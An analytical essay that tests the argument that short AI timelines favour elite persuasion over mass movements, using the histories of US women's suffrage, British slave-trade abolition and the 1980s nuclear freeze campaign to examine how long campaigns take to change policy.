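# Time Needed to Build a Mass Movement Under Short AI Timelines

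## The timing argument and how to date a movement's success

A mass movement is sustained collective action by large numbers of ordinary people, who work through organisations and public events to change what those in power do. Elite persuasion means trying to convince the few people who decide a policy, such as ministers, legislators, officials and company heads, without first raising public pressure. Campaigners on most causes use some of both. Among people who worry about advanced artificial intelligence (AI), the choice between the two has become largely a dispute about time, because many of them think little is left.

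A person with "short timelines" thinks transformative AI, meaning AI that changes society about as much as the industrial revolution did, will probably arrive within a few years, which here means before 2030. Forecasters often substitute something narrower, such as artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a system that matches people at most intellectual work. People who work on AI safety, which includes preventing such systems from escaping human control, have mostly relied on persuading elites so far. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* calls this the "inside game", in which advocates take jobs at AI companies or in government, or lobby from think tanks. Since 2023 PauseAI, a volunteer-based campaign to halt the development of more capable general-purpose AI, has been trying to build a public movement as well.

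### The argument in premises

The timing argument against that effort runs as follows.

1. Transformative AI may come within a few years.
2. Mass movements take decades to influence policy.
3. Elite persuasion takes months.
4. So people who want to influence AI policy in time should put their effort into elites.

*Should AI safety be a mass movement?*, a short forum post in favour of addressing policymakers and experts, contains a much milder version of this argument. Its only claim about relative speed, in the last of its three main reasons, is that lobbying policymakers "seems" quicker than shifting public opinion, and it adds that this matters if timelines are short. The post, which its author calls a rough outline, gives no figure in months or decades and no example of a movement that arrived too late, so the numbers in premises 2 and 3 need evidence from another source.

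The post's second point about time concerns when the public starts to care. It argues that most people attend to things that affect their daily lives, and will worry about catastrophic risk from AI only once the harm is concrete and severe, which may be too late. If so, even a movement that could organise in a month might not start until after the damage. The post concedes that climate activism weakens this point, since it is arguably a successful popular movement about a mainly future risk.

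Some people who are not hostile to movements support Premise 2. Transformer's article says the British campaign against the slave trade took two decades to get from its founding committee to an Act of Parliament, and concludes that this would be too slow for anyone who thinks AGI is imminent. In *The current AI strategic landscape*, a campaigner with long experience of fighting governments and corporations over inequality and emissions calls such contests slow going at best, and writes, "We likely do not have time for slow going." On the other side, da Rui and Fournes, in *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it*, plan to reach critical mass in two to three years, but have not yet done so.

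Premise 3 looks weaker. Social Change Lab, a group that studies protest, reviewed AI advocacy in a report that Transformer quotes, and found most of it "expert-driven, slow-moving, and disconnected from broader public energy". This describes the insider route, which the timing argument treats as fast.

Even if all three premises hold, the conclusion depends on further assumptions. The argument assumes that effort spent on one route is lost to the other, and that what an official grants in a few months is worth about as much as what a movement wins later. It also assumes a deadline, and the arrival of transformative AI may be the wrong one. *The date of AI Takeover* puts the deadline at the point of no return, the day on which people who want to reduce the risk lose most of their ability to do so, which might be years before the familiar milestones. An earlier deadline leaves less time for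 both routes and is worse for whichever is slower.

Speed is also only one of the objections to a movement. In *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement*, Leicht makes a case that hardly depends on it. He expects other causes to capture such a movement and its members to cling to policy demands that the technology has made obsolete. He also fears that politicians would dismiss genuine public concern as manufactured by funders. Even a movement that grew overnight would face these problems, so the dates of past campaigns cannot settle his objections, and he could be right even if premise 2 is badly wrong.

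### Mobilising, organising and waiting for the moment

The claim that movements are slow covers several activities that take different amounts of time. Mobilising means getting people who already agree to act, for example by marching or writing letters. Organising means training people and connecting them with one another so that they can act repeatedly. Da Rui and Fournes take the distinction from the political scientist Hahrie Han, and they point to Ella Baker, who built parts of the American civil rights movement by developing local people into leaders. A group can mobilise in days if it has a list of supporters and something to be angry about. Organising takes longer because each new organiser has to learn the work before teaching it to others.

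Campaigns also depend on events they do not control. A trigger event suddenly draws many people's attention to an issue and brings newcomers to a campaign. Participation can then surge far beyond the movement's standing base, a surge that the movement writers Mark and Paul Engler, whom da Rui and Fournes cite, call a "moment of the whirlwind". A policy window is a short period when a decision that was politically impossible becomes possible. The two often coincide, but a window can open without a trigger event, such as when an election changes who controls a legislature.

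NationofChange's *Where is the AI safety movement?* (2025) describes decades of grassroots work and scientific warnings before the climate movement's defining moment arrived with Greta Thunberg. The same facts make the movement look fast if it is timed from that moment and slow if it is timed from the first warnings.

### Five places to stop the clock

The end of the count is no firmer than the start. A campaign can influence policy in five stages, and each has its own date:

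- public attention, when large numbers of people notice the issue;
- official commitment, when someone with power promises to act;
- a binding rule, such as a statute or a constitutional amendment;
- enforcement, when the rule changes what happens in practice;
- survival, when the rule outlasts later attempts to repeal or weaken it.

A politician can promise action within weeks of a protest, while a rule can go unenforced for a generation after it is adopted. The contrast between "decades" for movements and "months" for lobbying comes partly from comparing the time a movement takes to win a working law with the time a lobbyist takes to win a minister's promise. American women's suffrage, a standard example of a slow movement, shows how much the measured time depends on which milestone is chosen.

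### Women's suffrage in the United States

The conventional length of this campaign is 72 years, the figure given in the Carrie Chapman Catt Center's *Carrie Chapman Catt (1859-1947)*. The count begins in 1848, when activists met at Seneca Falls, New York, to organise a movement for women's legal and political rights. It ends in 1920, when the states ratified the Nineteenth Amendment, which bars the United States and every state from denying anyone the vote because of sex.

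Other starting points are just as defensible. Google Arts & Culture's *How Did Women Win the 19th Amendment?* goes back to the 1830s. The National Park Service's *US Suffrage Timeline 1648 to 2016* records the first national women's rights convention in October 1850 in Worcester, Massachusetts, with almost 1,000 people from eleven states. Even 1848 became accepted as the starting date partly because of later politics. In her book, the historian Lisa Tetrault argues that Elizabeth Cady Stanton, Susan B. Anthony and their peers built up the story of Seneca Falls as the movement's birthplace over the following half-century. She also argues that the story helped Stanton and Anthony hold off rivals for the leadership (Carnegie Mellon University, 2014, *Carnegie Mellon's Lisa Tetrault Uncovers "The Myth of Seneca Falls"*).

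Mass action aimed at Congress came later. The U.S. Senate Historical Office's *Woman Suffrage Centennial* describes a petition drive that Stanton, Anthony and others organised during the debates on Reconstruction after the Civil War. The petitions reached Congress in the winter of 1866 and failed. Stanton and Anthony founded the National Woman Suffrage Association in 1869. In January 1878 Senator Aaron Sargent of California introduced the suffrage amendment, and suffragists testified before a Senate committee the next day. The committee's majority recommended postponing the matter indefinitely.

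The last plausible start is 1913. Democrats had just won the White House and the Senate, and suffragists saw a policy window. Alice Paul, one of their national leaders, planned a parade down Pennsylvania Avenue for 3 March, the eve of Woodrow Wilson's inauguration. Spectators blocked the route and, by the marchers' accounts, assaulted them while police stood by. Public sympathy rose sharply, so the parade also worked as a trigger event, though not in the way its planners had intended. On 31 July suffragists carried petitions with more than 75,000 signatures into the Capitol and called it the "Siege of the Senate". Ratification came seven years and five months after the parade.

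The table gives the number of years from five possible starts to three possible ends, by subtraction of calendar years.

| Start of the count | President and House back the amendment (1918) | Ratification (1920) | Voting Rights Act (1965) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seneca Falls convention (1848) | 70 | 72 | 117 |
| Petitions to Congress (1866) | 52 | 54 | 99 |
| National Woman Suffrage Association (1869) | 49 | 51 | 96 |
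| Amendment introduced in the Senate (1878) | 40 | 42 | 87 |
| Washington parade (1913) | 5 | 7 | 52 |

Official commitment arguably began in June 1882, when a Senate committee first reported in favour of an amendment, but the full Senate took almost five years to vote and then rejected it by 34 to 16. A more consequential commitment came on 9 January 1918, when Wilson publicly declared his support, according to the Library of Congress. The House passed the amendment the next day, but the Senate did not pass it until June 1919.

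The binding rule also has more than one date. Wyoming was the only state with full suffrage for women in 1890, and by 1913 there were nine. Millions of women could therefore vote before 1920, so the campaign had already succeeded for them. Ratification changed little for many others. According to the U.S. Senate's timeline of the amendment, some states continued to disenfranchise African American women and men well into the mid-twentieth century. The timeline ends with the Voting Rights Act of 1965, which provided means of enforcement. As for survival, the amendment remains in force.

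Which row is right depends on the question. The rows near the top show how long a cause takes to go from a few advocates to national law. The 1913 row shows how long a concentrated national campaign takes once the groundwork exists. It gives the campaign of the 1910s too much credit, because that campaign inherited sympathetic senators, nine suffrage states and decades of organisation. For someone deciding today whether to back an AI movement, the useful figure would be the time from that movement's present position to the stage that matters before the deadline, which no row gives directly.

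The 1913 row also doesn't establish cause. The parade and the siege did not win over the Senate, where the next vote, in 1914, was 35 to 34 in favour, eleven short of the two-thirds an amendment requires. In June 1919 the Senate voted 56 to 25 in favour. The U.S. Capitol Visitor Center attributes the shift in public opinion to women's contributions during the First World War and a growing sense of democracy. The National Archives' account of the 19th Amendment dates the change in the political balance to New York's adoption of women's suffrage in 1917 and to Wilson's support. The Democrats then lost both chambers in the 1918 midterms, so a new Congress took the final vote. Suffragists contributed to some of these events, above all in New York, but they did not cause the war.

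Suffragists also lobbied senators in person for decades, some of them as the wives and daughters of members of Congress. Senators listened courteously and did little, which is evidence against the view that elite persuasion is reliably quick. A defender of premise 3 could fairly reply that most of these lobbyists had no vote to offer or withhold, and that a modern expert briefing a minister is better placed. Mass pressure and personal lobbying ran side by side for so long that no one can attribute the result to either alone.

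Success by elite persuasion raises the same difficulties. *Should AI safety be a mass movement?* counts President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI among policies made without regard to voters' opinions. One could date the effort behind it from the first meeting with his officials or from the first research papers on the risk, many years earlier. President Trump later rescinded the order, so the effort failed if success requires the policy to survive.

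For every case from here on, whether the campaigners marched or wrote memos, we date each stage the campaign reached and then ask what else could have caused the result. The obvious candidates are wars, elections, changes of party control, and the possibility that the people in charge had already made up their minds.

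## Abolition of the British slave trade, 1787 to 1807

The campaign against the British slave trade took two decades, as Transformer's article says in arguing that movements take too long. Twelve men founded the London abolition committee on 22 May 1787, and the Act that ended the trade received royal assent on 25 March 1807. But the campaigners had a national movement within a year and a favourable vote in the House of Commons within five. They spent the other fifteen years trying to turn that vote into law.

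| Event | Date | Time since the committee's founding |
|---|---|---|
| First wave of petitions, about 100 | Early 1788 | Under 1 year |
| Act limiting crowding on slave ships | Summer 1788 | Just over 1 year |
| Commons vote for gradual abolition | 3 April 1792 | 4 years 10 months |
| Act against supplying foreign colonies | 23 May 1806 | 19 years |
| Act abolishing the trade | 25 March 1807 | 19 years 10 months |
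| Act emancipating slaves in British colonies | 1833 | 46 years |

### How a national campaign formed within a year

The campaign's rapid growth in 1787 depended on slower work that Quakers had begun four years earlier. Jones (1998), in *The mobilisation of public opinion against the slave trade and slavery*, describes how they petitioned Parliament in 1783 and formed two small committees. The committees lobbied MPs, tried to convert slave traders and planters, and placed anti-slavery extracts in provincial newspapers. They also sent out 11,000 copies of a tract through about 150 correspondents. The lobbying seems to have won over only a few MPs, and the West India interest (the planters, the merchants who traded with them and their allies in Parliament) took little notice. Four years of this work, mostly aimed at persuading elites, changed no policy, but it left a national distribution network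 and tested arguments.

Nine of the committee's twelve founders in 1787 were Quakers. According to History of Information, Quakers could not stand for Parliament, so the three Anglicans, including the young campaigner Thomas Clarkson, gave the committee a better chance of influence there. William Wilberforce led the cause in the Commons. Each committee member wrote to twelve friends, and by mid-July the committee had a list of about 130 "country correspondents". Clarkson set off in June to collect evidence, carrying letters of introduction from Quakers. In Bristol, eight of the nine sympathisers he met through these introductions were Quakers. He eventually covered more than 35,000 miles, according to It Wisnae Us' *The Campaign to Abolish the Slave Trade*.

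The petitions began in Manchester, where local abolitionists were already organising one when Clarkson arrived in late October 1787. They launched it in December. They had fewer contacts than the London abolitionists, so they paid for publicity. They spent almost £130 on printing their resolutions in newspapers across Britain and Ireland, and over £50 on letters asking mayors and magistrates to raise petitions. Within weeks most large towns were raising petitions, and more than 100 reached Parliament in early 1788.

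Historians disagree about who led the campaign. Seymour Drescher argues that Manchester turned a low-key London lobby into a popular movement, while John Oldfield thinks the London committee controlled the timing. Jones takes a position between them. The London committee had mentioned petitions in its first circular but did not call for them until campaigners in Manchester had acted, and Manchester's leaders had followed the Quakers' example. On any of these accounts, the campaigners mobilised in months because other people had already spent years organising.

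Parliament then slowed the abolitionists down. In February 1788, when only fourteen petitions had been presented, the government had the Privy Council investigate the trade, probably in response to public anger. The London committee stopped encouraging new petitions and turned to collecting evidence. That year Sir William Dolben, an MP horrified by a visit to a slave ship, won a law limiting how many captives a ship could carry for its size. The abolitionists kept their distance from the law because regulating the trade might imply that it was legitimate. In 1789 the West India interest demanded that the Commons hear its own evidence, and Wilberforce gave way. When he finally got a vote, in April 1791, he lost by 163 to 88.

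### The sugar boycott and the vote of April 1792

After that defeat, William Fox, a pamphleteer working independently of the London committee, urged the public to give up West Indian sugar. He calculated that anyone who ate a pound of it consumed two ounces of human flesh. Jones argues that the boycott helped the movement recruit, though it did not end the trade. Every household could take part, including people with no vote, and supporters built on the boycott by forming new committees and organizing petitions.

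The committee prepared its second wave of petitions in secret. In 1789, defenders of the trade had submitted thirty-two petitions to the Commons just before a debate, while only one petition supported abolition. This time the committee told its agents to distribute a cheap summary of the parliamentary evidence and not to mention petitions until the time came. Parliament received 519 petitions in 1792. The National Library of Scotland counts 185 from Scotland, where William Dickson had spent three months touring for the committee. New Internationalist's *Anti-slavery pioneers* (2007) puts the number of signatures at more than 350,000, and other estimates go as high as 400,000.

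On 2 April Wilberforce again moved for immediate abolition. Henry Dundas, the home secretary, proposed adding the word "gradually". MPs accepted the amendment by 193 to 125 and passed the amended resolution by 230 to 85 (Mullen 2021, *Henry Dundas*). Later that month they voted to end the trade on 1 January 1796.

Comparing these numbers with the same Parliament's vote a year earlier gives a rough idea of what the petitions achieved. If the 85 outright opponents backed "gradually" as the lesser evil, about 108 MPs sincerely preferred gradual abolition. Together with the 125 who voted against the word, that makes 233, close to the 230 who passed the resolution. On that assumption, support for immediate abolition rose from 88 to about 125 in twelve months, and another hundred or so MPs felt they had to support abolition in some form. We can't attribute the whole shift to the petitions, because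 attendance differed between the two votes and Dundas had offered waverers an easy compromise.

### Why the law took another fifteen years

The House of Lords was the first to stop the measure. On 8 May 1792 it voted by 63 to 36 to hold its own inquiry, heard witnesses on six days, and broke off on 5 June without voting on abolition. Peers did not depend on voters. One of the King's sons spoke against abolition in the debate, and George III privately opposed it too.

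The West India interest was also better than the abolitionists at working inside Parliament. Mullen reports that between 55 and 64 MPs had West Indian connections during the 1790s, against about thirty committed abolitionists. In 1792–3 the defenders of the trade spent over £2,000, twice the abolitionists' budget. Four days after the Commons vote, one of their merchants wrote that he was glad "the negotiation is begun with Mr Dundas". The word "gradually" had taken the trade's defenders by surprise, but they soon saw how to use it. Dundas insisted that abolition needed the cooperation of colonial assemblies, which slave owners controlled and which would never have agreed.

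Events abroad helped the opponents of abolition. In August 1791 enslaved people in Saint-Domingue, the French colony that became Haiti, rose against their owners, and the planters' allies warned that abolition would spread revolt to British islands. The French Revolution made any popular campaign look dangerous. Pitt's government had already banned seditious meetings and publications when war with France began in February 1793. HistoryNet quotes an earl who equated abolition with "liberty and equality". Mass petitions, the movement's strongest tactic in 1792, now aroused suspicion, and Discovering Bristol's *Legislation in Parliament* says popular support sometimes hurt the cause by frightening the government.

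The war also gave ministers a direct interest in the trade. Between 1795 and 1808 the army bought about 13,400 enslaved men for its West India regiments, which made the government the largest single buyer.

Wilberforce kept trying, but in March 1796 the Commons rejected an abolition bill by 74 votes to 70. Ten or twelve of his usual supporters were away in the country or at the opera. Dundas, by now secretary of state for war, had spoken against the bill, and thirteen MPs aligned with him voted against it. If the absent supporters had voted, the bill would probably have passed the Commons, though the Lords might still have rejected it.

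Historians disagree about how much Dundas mattered. Mullen considers him instrumental in the delay, but accepts that "gradually" set a precedent that later helped abolition. Dundas's biographer Michael Fry argues that the compromise eased abolition into law. The historian T. M. Devine now thinks ending the trade in the 1790s was "well-nigh impossible" whatever Dundas did. During the delay, from 1793 until the trade ended, British ships carried more than 583,000 Africans across the Atlantic.

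These years suggest that elite persuasion can be slow. The abolitionists had persuaded the prime minister, William Pitt. He was a friend of Wilberforce and spoke repeatedly for abolition, but he never got his cabinet to agree on it. As late as 1804, when a bill had passed the Commons, his ministers put the subject off until the next year.

### The war measure of 1806

After the Commons rejected another bill in 1805, the abolitionists tried a narrower one that banned British traders from supplying slaves to foreign colonies. It also tightened an order of August 1805 that restricted imports into colonies Britain had captured during the war, and stopped foreign slave ships from fitting out in British ports. Accounts usually credit the idea to James Stephen, a lawyer and Wilberforce's brother-in-law, whom Surf Wiki calls the chief architect of the 1807 Act. The Attorney-General introduced the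 bill for the government.

The bill's supporters presented it as a blow against France. According to the BBC's *Reasons for the success of the abolitionist campaign in 1807*, the abolitionists in Parliament secretly agreed to pretend to ignore it. Their opponents understood its effect by the third reading, but the bill became law on 23 May 1806. Discovering Bristol's *The final years of campaigning* says the measure would destroy between two-thirds and three-quarters of the British trade. That is a high estimate, since supply to foreign powers made up almost half of the traffic in 1791, although the captured colonies would have added to that share by 1806.

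Presenting the ban on the foreign slave trade as a war measure does not by itself explain why it passed within weeks after eighteen years of petitions had failed, because the same argument had already failed once. Wilberforce had proposed such a ban in 1793 and again in 1794, when Britain was also at war with France. The second time, his opponents could hardly defend supplying an enemy, and the Commons passed the bill by 56 to 38, but the Lords rejected it.

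The government had changed, however. Dundas's political career had collapsed with his impeachment in 1805. Pitt died in January 1806, and the new ministry included Charles James Fox, who had attacked the trade in the Commons for years. The abolitionists had not created this policy window, but they were ready for it with a bill they knew how to argue for. On 10 June 1806 Fox moved a resolution for total abolition, and told MPs that if he achieved only this he would think his life well spent (African Business, 2011, *Slavery British MPs in their own words*). In July Parliament barred new ships from entering the trade for two years, which kept merchants from expanding their fleets before the general ban passed in March 1807.

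Public campaigning also continued after the defeat of 1805. According to UK Parliament's *Parliament abolishes the slave trade*, the London committee sent Clarkson back to the local committees to prepare another round of petitions, and the 1806 bill became a focus for them. Abolitionists in Parliament kept quiet about the bill while their supporters outside were being asked to campaign publicly for it.

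### What caused abolition

Eric Williams gave the best-known economic explanation in *Capitalism and Slavery* (1944), arguing that the West Indian economy declined after the American Revolution and made abolition convenient. Few historians now accept his dating of the decline. The 1790s were a boom decade for sugar, and Drescher called abolition "econocide" because Britain was damaging a profitable business. Even without a decline in British sugar, self-interest gave MPs a reason to support the Act of 1806, which denied labour to foreign plantations that competed with British ones.

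Resistance by enslaved people both delayed and hastened abolition. The rising in Saint-Domingue frightened Parliament in 1792. EBSCO's *Act on the Abolition of the Slave Trade in the British Empire* maintains that, in the longer run, revolts in the French Caribbean persuaded many members that ending the trade was in Britain's interest.

It is harder to judge whether popular pressure or parliamentary tactics mattered more. Popular pressure peaked in 1792 without producing a ban, and the 1807 ban followed a much smaller mobilisation, which favours the tactical explanation. But quiet lobbying from 1783 to 1787 had achieved almost nothing, and the Commons majority of 1792 appeared only after hundreds of thousands of people had signed petitions. Jones criticises some recent histories for treating the public as a mere resource for the abolitionist elite, or for leaving mass activity out of the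 explanation. Most plausibly, the petitions forced Parliament to address abolition, and a new ministry and a well-chosen bill determined when it banned the trade. Nobody knows whether Fox's colleagues would have taken up the cause without the earlier public campaign.

Emancipation was a separate campaign. The London committee kept its demand narrow, publicly denying in 1788 that it sought to end slavery itself. A new movement took up emancipation in 1823 and won an Act in 1833, partly through the provincial networks that the first campaign had built. Timing abolitionism from 1787 to 1833 therefore combines two campaigns and the long gap between them.

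The 1807 ban took hold quickly. Mullen's figures for British trafficking stop in 1808, and Parliament never lifted the ban. Only the step from a Commons majority to a law was slow, because it needed the Lords and a willing cabinet, and neither had much to fear from petitioners. A campaigner in 1787 who needed results within five years would have had a Commons resolution and a promise that the trade would end on 1 January 1796, but the trade continued for eleven years after that date.

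## The nuclear weapons freeze campaign, 1980 to 1987

In April 1980 Randall Forsberg, an American defence researcher, and three religious peace groups published a four-page proposal, the "Call to Halt the Nuclear Arms Race". Twenty-six months later nearly a million people rallied in New York for a freeze on nuclear weapons. Forsberg needed two hostile governments to stop at the same time, which was not true of the abolitionists, who had needed only one parliament to end their country's slave trade. That makes the freeze the closest historical parallel to current demands that rival states halt the development of more powerful AI. The United States and the Soviet Union never agreed to a freeze, but in December 1987 they signed a treaty eliminating their land-based intermediate-range nuclear missiles. Historians still disagree about how much the campaign contributed to the treaty.

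### Forsberg's proposal

Under the Call, both countries would adopt an "immediate, mutual freeze on all further testing, production and deployment" of nuclear weapons, and of the missiles and new aircraft designed mainly to deliver them. The reasoning, according to *The SDI* (Santese, 2023), was that each side already had enough warheads to destroy the other many times over, so building more added danger without adding safety. "Counterforce" weapons were seen as the worst danger because they could destroy the other side's missiles before launch. A freeze would hold both arsenals where they were and leave reductions to later negotiations.

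The word "mutual" was important because peace groups were already promoting a moratorium that the United States would adopt alone. In December 1979 Forsberg told a meeting of Mobilization for Survival, an anti-nuclear coalition, that most Americans would agree with them if they asked both sides for the same thing. The historian Lawrence Wittner, who interviewed her, gives this account in *The Nuclear Freeze and Its Impact*. She similarly told a reporter for Time's *Thinking About The Unthinkable* that the goal had to be "simple, effective and bilateral in order to involve people".

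Forsberg also claimed that each government could check the other's compliance using existing means, such as satellites, and more easily than under SALT I and II, the arms agreements of the 1970s. A complete halt is easier to check than a numerical limit in one respect, because a single missile test violates it, without any need to count weapons. A halt to production was harder to check because satellites can't show what workers are making inside a warhead factory.

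Her opponents mainly objected that the two sides were not equal. If they were equal, as Forsberg argued, the United States would lose little by stopping. But Reagan said that the Soviet Union had a "margin of superiority", that a freeze would make it permanent, and that Moscow would then have no reason to negotiate cuts.

### From local ballots to Central Park

| Event | Date | Time since the Call |
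|---|---|---|
| Votes in western Massachusetts | November 1980 | 7 months |
| First national conference | March 1981 | 11 months |
| Freeze resolution in the Senate | 10 March 1982 | 1 year 11 months |
| New York rally | 12 June 1982 | 2 years 2 months |
| House replaces the freeze text, 204–202 | 5 August 1982 | 2 years 4 months |
| Main state referendums | 2 November 1982 | 2 years 7 months |
| House passes a freeze resolution | 4 May 1983 | 3 years 1 month |
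| Senate sets the freeze aside | 31 October 1983 | 3 years 6 months |
| Treaty on intermediate-range missiles | December 1987 | 7 years 8 months |

Forsberg's plan for 1980 to 1984 was to win over peace organisations, then major interest groups, then the middle-class public, and only then enter electoral politics. But activists in western Massachusetts began organising a referendum before the Call had even appeared. Henry Maar writes in *A Force to be Reckoned With* that the peace activist Randall Kehler started this work in January 1980, inspired by a freeze amendment that Senator Mark Hatfield had proposed the year before. The national leaders were dismayed, because a defeat would have hurt them, but the freeze won in 59 of the 62 towns that voted. Many of those towns chose Reagan for president on the same day.

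By the end of 1981 the campaign had tens of thousands of new activists in 43 states (Peterson 2011, *Peace Through Strength or Strength Through Peace*), but the national press still treated the anti-nuclear movement as mainly a European story. That changed in March 1982, when the Republican Mark Hatfield and the Democrat Edward Kennedy introduced a freeze resolution in the Senate. In a Newsweek poll that month, 60 per cent of respondents favoured a freeze, though 43 per cent had not heard of the campaign. The senators were responding to a movement that was already growing, but they also made it much more visible, so elites were responsible for some of its growth in 1982.

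The same month, 159 of 180 Vermont town meetings backed a freeze. The New York rally in June was the largest political demonstration the country had seen, and the campaign delivered petitions with more than 2.3 million signatures to the American and Soviet missions to the United Nations. In the autumn, ten states, the District of Columbia and 37 cities and counties voted on a freeze. It passed in nine of the states and all but three of the localities. By the campaign's own figures, which Santese reports, 60 per cent of voters said yes. In California, Reagan's home state, the vote was much closer, at 52 to 48.

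### How the campaign reached mass scale in three years

As in Britain in 1787, the campaign grew quickly and drew on organisations that others had spent years building. The American Friends Service Committee (a Quaker body), Clergy and Laity Concerned and the Fellowship of Reconciliation published the Call with Forsberg's institute and circulated it through their networks. Forsberg had been speaking to peace groups since 1975. Churches then took the proposal to people who would not have joined a peace group. Most large denominations endorsed it, and in November 1982 the American Catholic bishops debated a letter condemning the arms race. Physicians for Social Responsibility and the Union of Concerned Scientists, which were already warning the public about nuclear war, supplied experts.

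Officials in Washington made the public afraid of nuclear war. In October 1981 Reagan said that a limited nuclear war was possible, apparently meaning one confined to Europe. In May 1982 the New York Times reported that the Pentagon had a strategy for fighting a long nuclear war. The Federation of American Scientists' *Reagan Administration Confronts the Freeze and a Rising Popular Consciousness* (1982) ironically credited the administration with creating the conditions for a revolt. Peterson cites the recession as another cause. Reagan was raising military spending by about 9 per cent a year while cutting 83 social programmes, and unemployment reached 10.8 per cent at the end of 1982. The slogan of the New York rally, "Freeze the Arms Race—Fund Human Needs", combined the two grievances.

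Local votes gave people frightened of nuclear war a way to act. Few Americans could influence arms talks in Geneva, but anyone could propose a motion at a town meeting and perhaps win it within weeks. By November 1983 more than 370 city councils had endorsed a freeze, and so had one or both chambers of the legislature in 23 states. Because these votes were not binding, they were easy to win, but the White House could easily ignore them.

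The campaign also had less persuading to do than its growth suggests. In June 1981, before most people had heard of it, 72 per cent of Americans told Gallup they would favour an agreement with the Soviet Union to build no more nuclear weapons. Five polls in 1983 found average support for the freeze of 72 per cent. The questions differed, so the match is partly luck, but the figures give little sign that the campaign converted many opponents. It mobilised an existing majority. A movement that has to build a majority first will probably need longer.

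### Why no freeze became policy

Congress could not impose a freeze by itself, because a freeze required an agreement with Moscow that only the president could negotiate. The campaign's allies in Congress could at most pass a resolution to urge Reagan to seek one. American voters could press only one of the two governments, as Peterson points out, since Soviet leaders faced no comparable opposition at home.

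In August 1982, the House voted by a two-vote margin to replace the freeze resolution with a text that Reagan preferred. Under the substitute, the United States and the Soviet Union would freeze their strategic forces only after cutting them sharply to equal levels (Congressional Research Service, 1982). The midterm elections then strengthened the Democrats, and on 4 May 1983 the House passed a freeze resolution by 278 to 149.

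By then opponents had amended the resolution heavily. According to the summary in Voteview's *98th Congress > House > Vote 83* (1983), negotiators would decide "when and how" to achieve a freeze, and the United States could keep modernising and deploying nuclear weapons until both countries had ratified one. Even then, each side could replace old weapons one for one with others of the same type. Mackay reported from Washington in *The nuclear freeze resolution* that Republicans also won a clause ending the freeze if reductions did not follow within a reasonable time. After 42 hours of debate, the Republican leader, Bob Michel, declared with some justification that "the pure 'freeze' has lost". The next day Reagan welcomed the amendments but still rejected the resolution (Reagan Library, 1983).

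The Republican-majority Senate voted 58 to 40 on 31 October to kill Kennedy's version and signalled support for Reagan's alternative, a "build-down", according to The Christian Science Monitor's *News In Brief* (1983). Kennedy tried again a year later and lost by 55 to 42 (Voteview, *98th Congress > Senate > Vote 654*, 1984). Even with a Senate majority, the freeze would have faced an almost certain veto, according to NZPA-Reuter's *Symbolic freeze vote tied to arms cuts*, and the House majority was seven votes short of the two-thirds needed to override one.

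Many legislators had also found that they lost nothing by supporting the freeze. Maar notes that Congress authorised money for the MX, a new missile with ten warheads, soon after the House passed the resolution. He blames this on the campaign's move from local organising to Washington, where politicians adopted its popular slogan but weakened its content. A similar tension had appeared in California, where the campaign spent about $2 million on advertising. One activist complained that the advertising did nothing to build a network that could produce a hundred letters, or twenty people for a sit-in, at short notice.

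Reagan adopted much of the campaigners' language. On 23 March 1983, a week after the House debate opened, he announced the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), a research programme for a shield against missiles, and presented it as a way to free the world from the threat of nuclear war. Santese argues that this weakened the movement. The campaign's leaders found it hard to rally people against a research project and organised no public events specifically about it. The House still passed the resolution six weeks later, so the speech's effect on the movement must have been gradual. In September 1983 a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner, and Maar thinks this also weakened public support for an agreement with Moscow.

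The freeze had majority support in the polls, but that support did not decide the 1984 presidential election. The Democrats put the freeze in their platform and their candidate, Walter Mondale, supported it, but Reagan won 49 states with 59 per cent of the vote. If 72 per cent of voters still favoured a freeze that November, at least half of Reagan's voters must have favoured it without basing their vote on it. Press coverage had already dropped sharply after 1983, and in 1987 the campaign merged with an older group, the National Committee for a Sane Nuclear Policy.

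### Did the campaign move Reagan towards arms control?

Before becoming president, Reagan had opposed every nuclear arms agreement his predecessors negotiated. By the time he left office, he had signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, and negotiations for a further treaty on long-range weapons were well advanced. Wittner gives most of the credit to the freeze campaign and its counterparts abroad. Others credit Reagan's beliefs, the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev, or American military strength.

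The evidence that the campaign influenced the White House is strongest for the spring of 1982. Within weeks of the Kennedy–Hatfield resolution, the White House set up an interdepartmental group to counter the freeze. Its chair, Robert McFarlane, who later became national security adviser, told members and their deputies to make at least four public appearances each in the next thirty days. On 17 April Reagan said for the first time that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". On 9 May, sixteen months into his presidency, he proposed talks on cutting long-range missiles. Santese uses the group's own papers to show that this speech put the group's recommendations into effect. These papers are better evidence than memoirs because officials wrote them for one another and had no reason to exaggerate the activists' influence.

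But the papers mainly explain the timing of the offer and how Reagan presented it. The offer itself demanded large cuts in land-based missiles, in which the Soviet Union was ahead, and many observers thought he had designed it to fail. In *Domestic Sources of Preferences for Arms Cooperation*, Jeffrey Knopf (1998) criticises scholars who treat the public as merely reacting to its leaders. He argues that protest can force arms control onto a government's agenda. This fits the events of 1982 better than Wittner's larger claims do, because the government had to do something about nuclear danger but not necessarily what the protesters asked.

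Congress was a second channel of influence. In December 1982 it withheld production money for the MX missile. *The Freeze Movement Versus Reagan* (Cockburn and Ridgeway, 1983) called this the first successful rebellion against a major weapons programme in American history and credited the freeze. The administration had also failed to find a convincing way of basing the missile. In Wittner's *Reagan and Nuclear Disarmament*, McFarlane recalls that winning money for weapons required political support, which in turn required a credible arms control policy. The administration eventually got fifty of the two hundred MX missiles it had wanted. George Shultz, Reagan's secretary of state from mid-1982, later said that the difficulty of deploying such missiles was a reason to push for an agreement.

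Good evidence also supports the rival explanation, which credits Reagan's own beliefs. In 1945, when atomic scientists began campaigning for international control of the bomb, he belonged to a group that wanted the same and hoped to abolish atomic weapons. Peterson argues that Reagan never gave up that hope and saw the military build-up as a way to make both sides negotiate deep cuts. Peterson also thinks Wittner overlooks the movement's failure to influence policy in Reagan's second term, when the treaty was signed. Books by Paul Lettow and by Martin and Annelise Anderson also present Reagan as sincerely wanting to abolish nuclear weapons, though Maar criticises these books for neglecting domestic politics.

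A remark Reagan made to Shultz in the autumn of 1983 supports both sides. He said that "if things get hotter and hotter and arms control remains an issue", he might go to the Soviet leader and propose eliminating all nuclear weapons. The proposal probably came from his own convictions, since few presidents would have thought of it, but the condition he attached to it was political.

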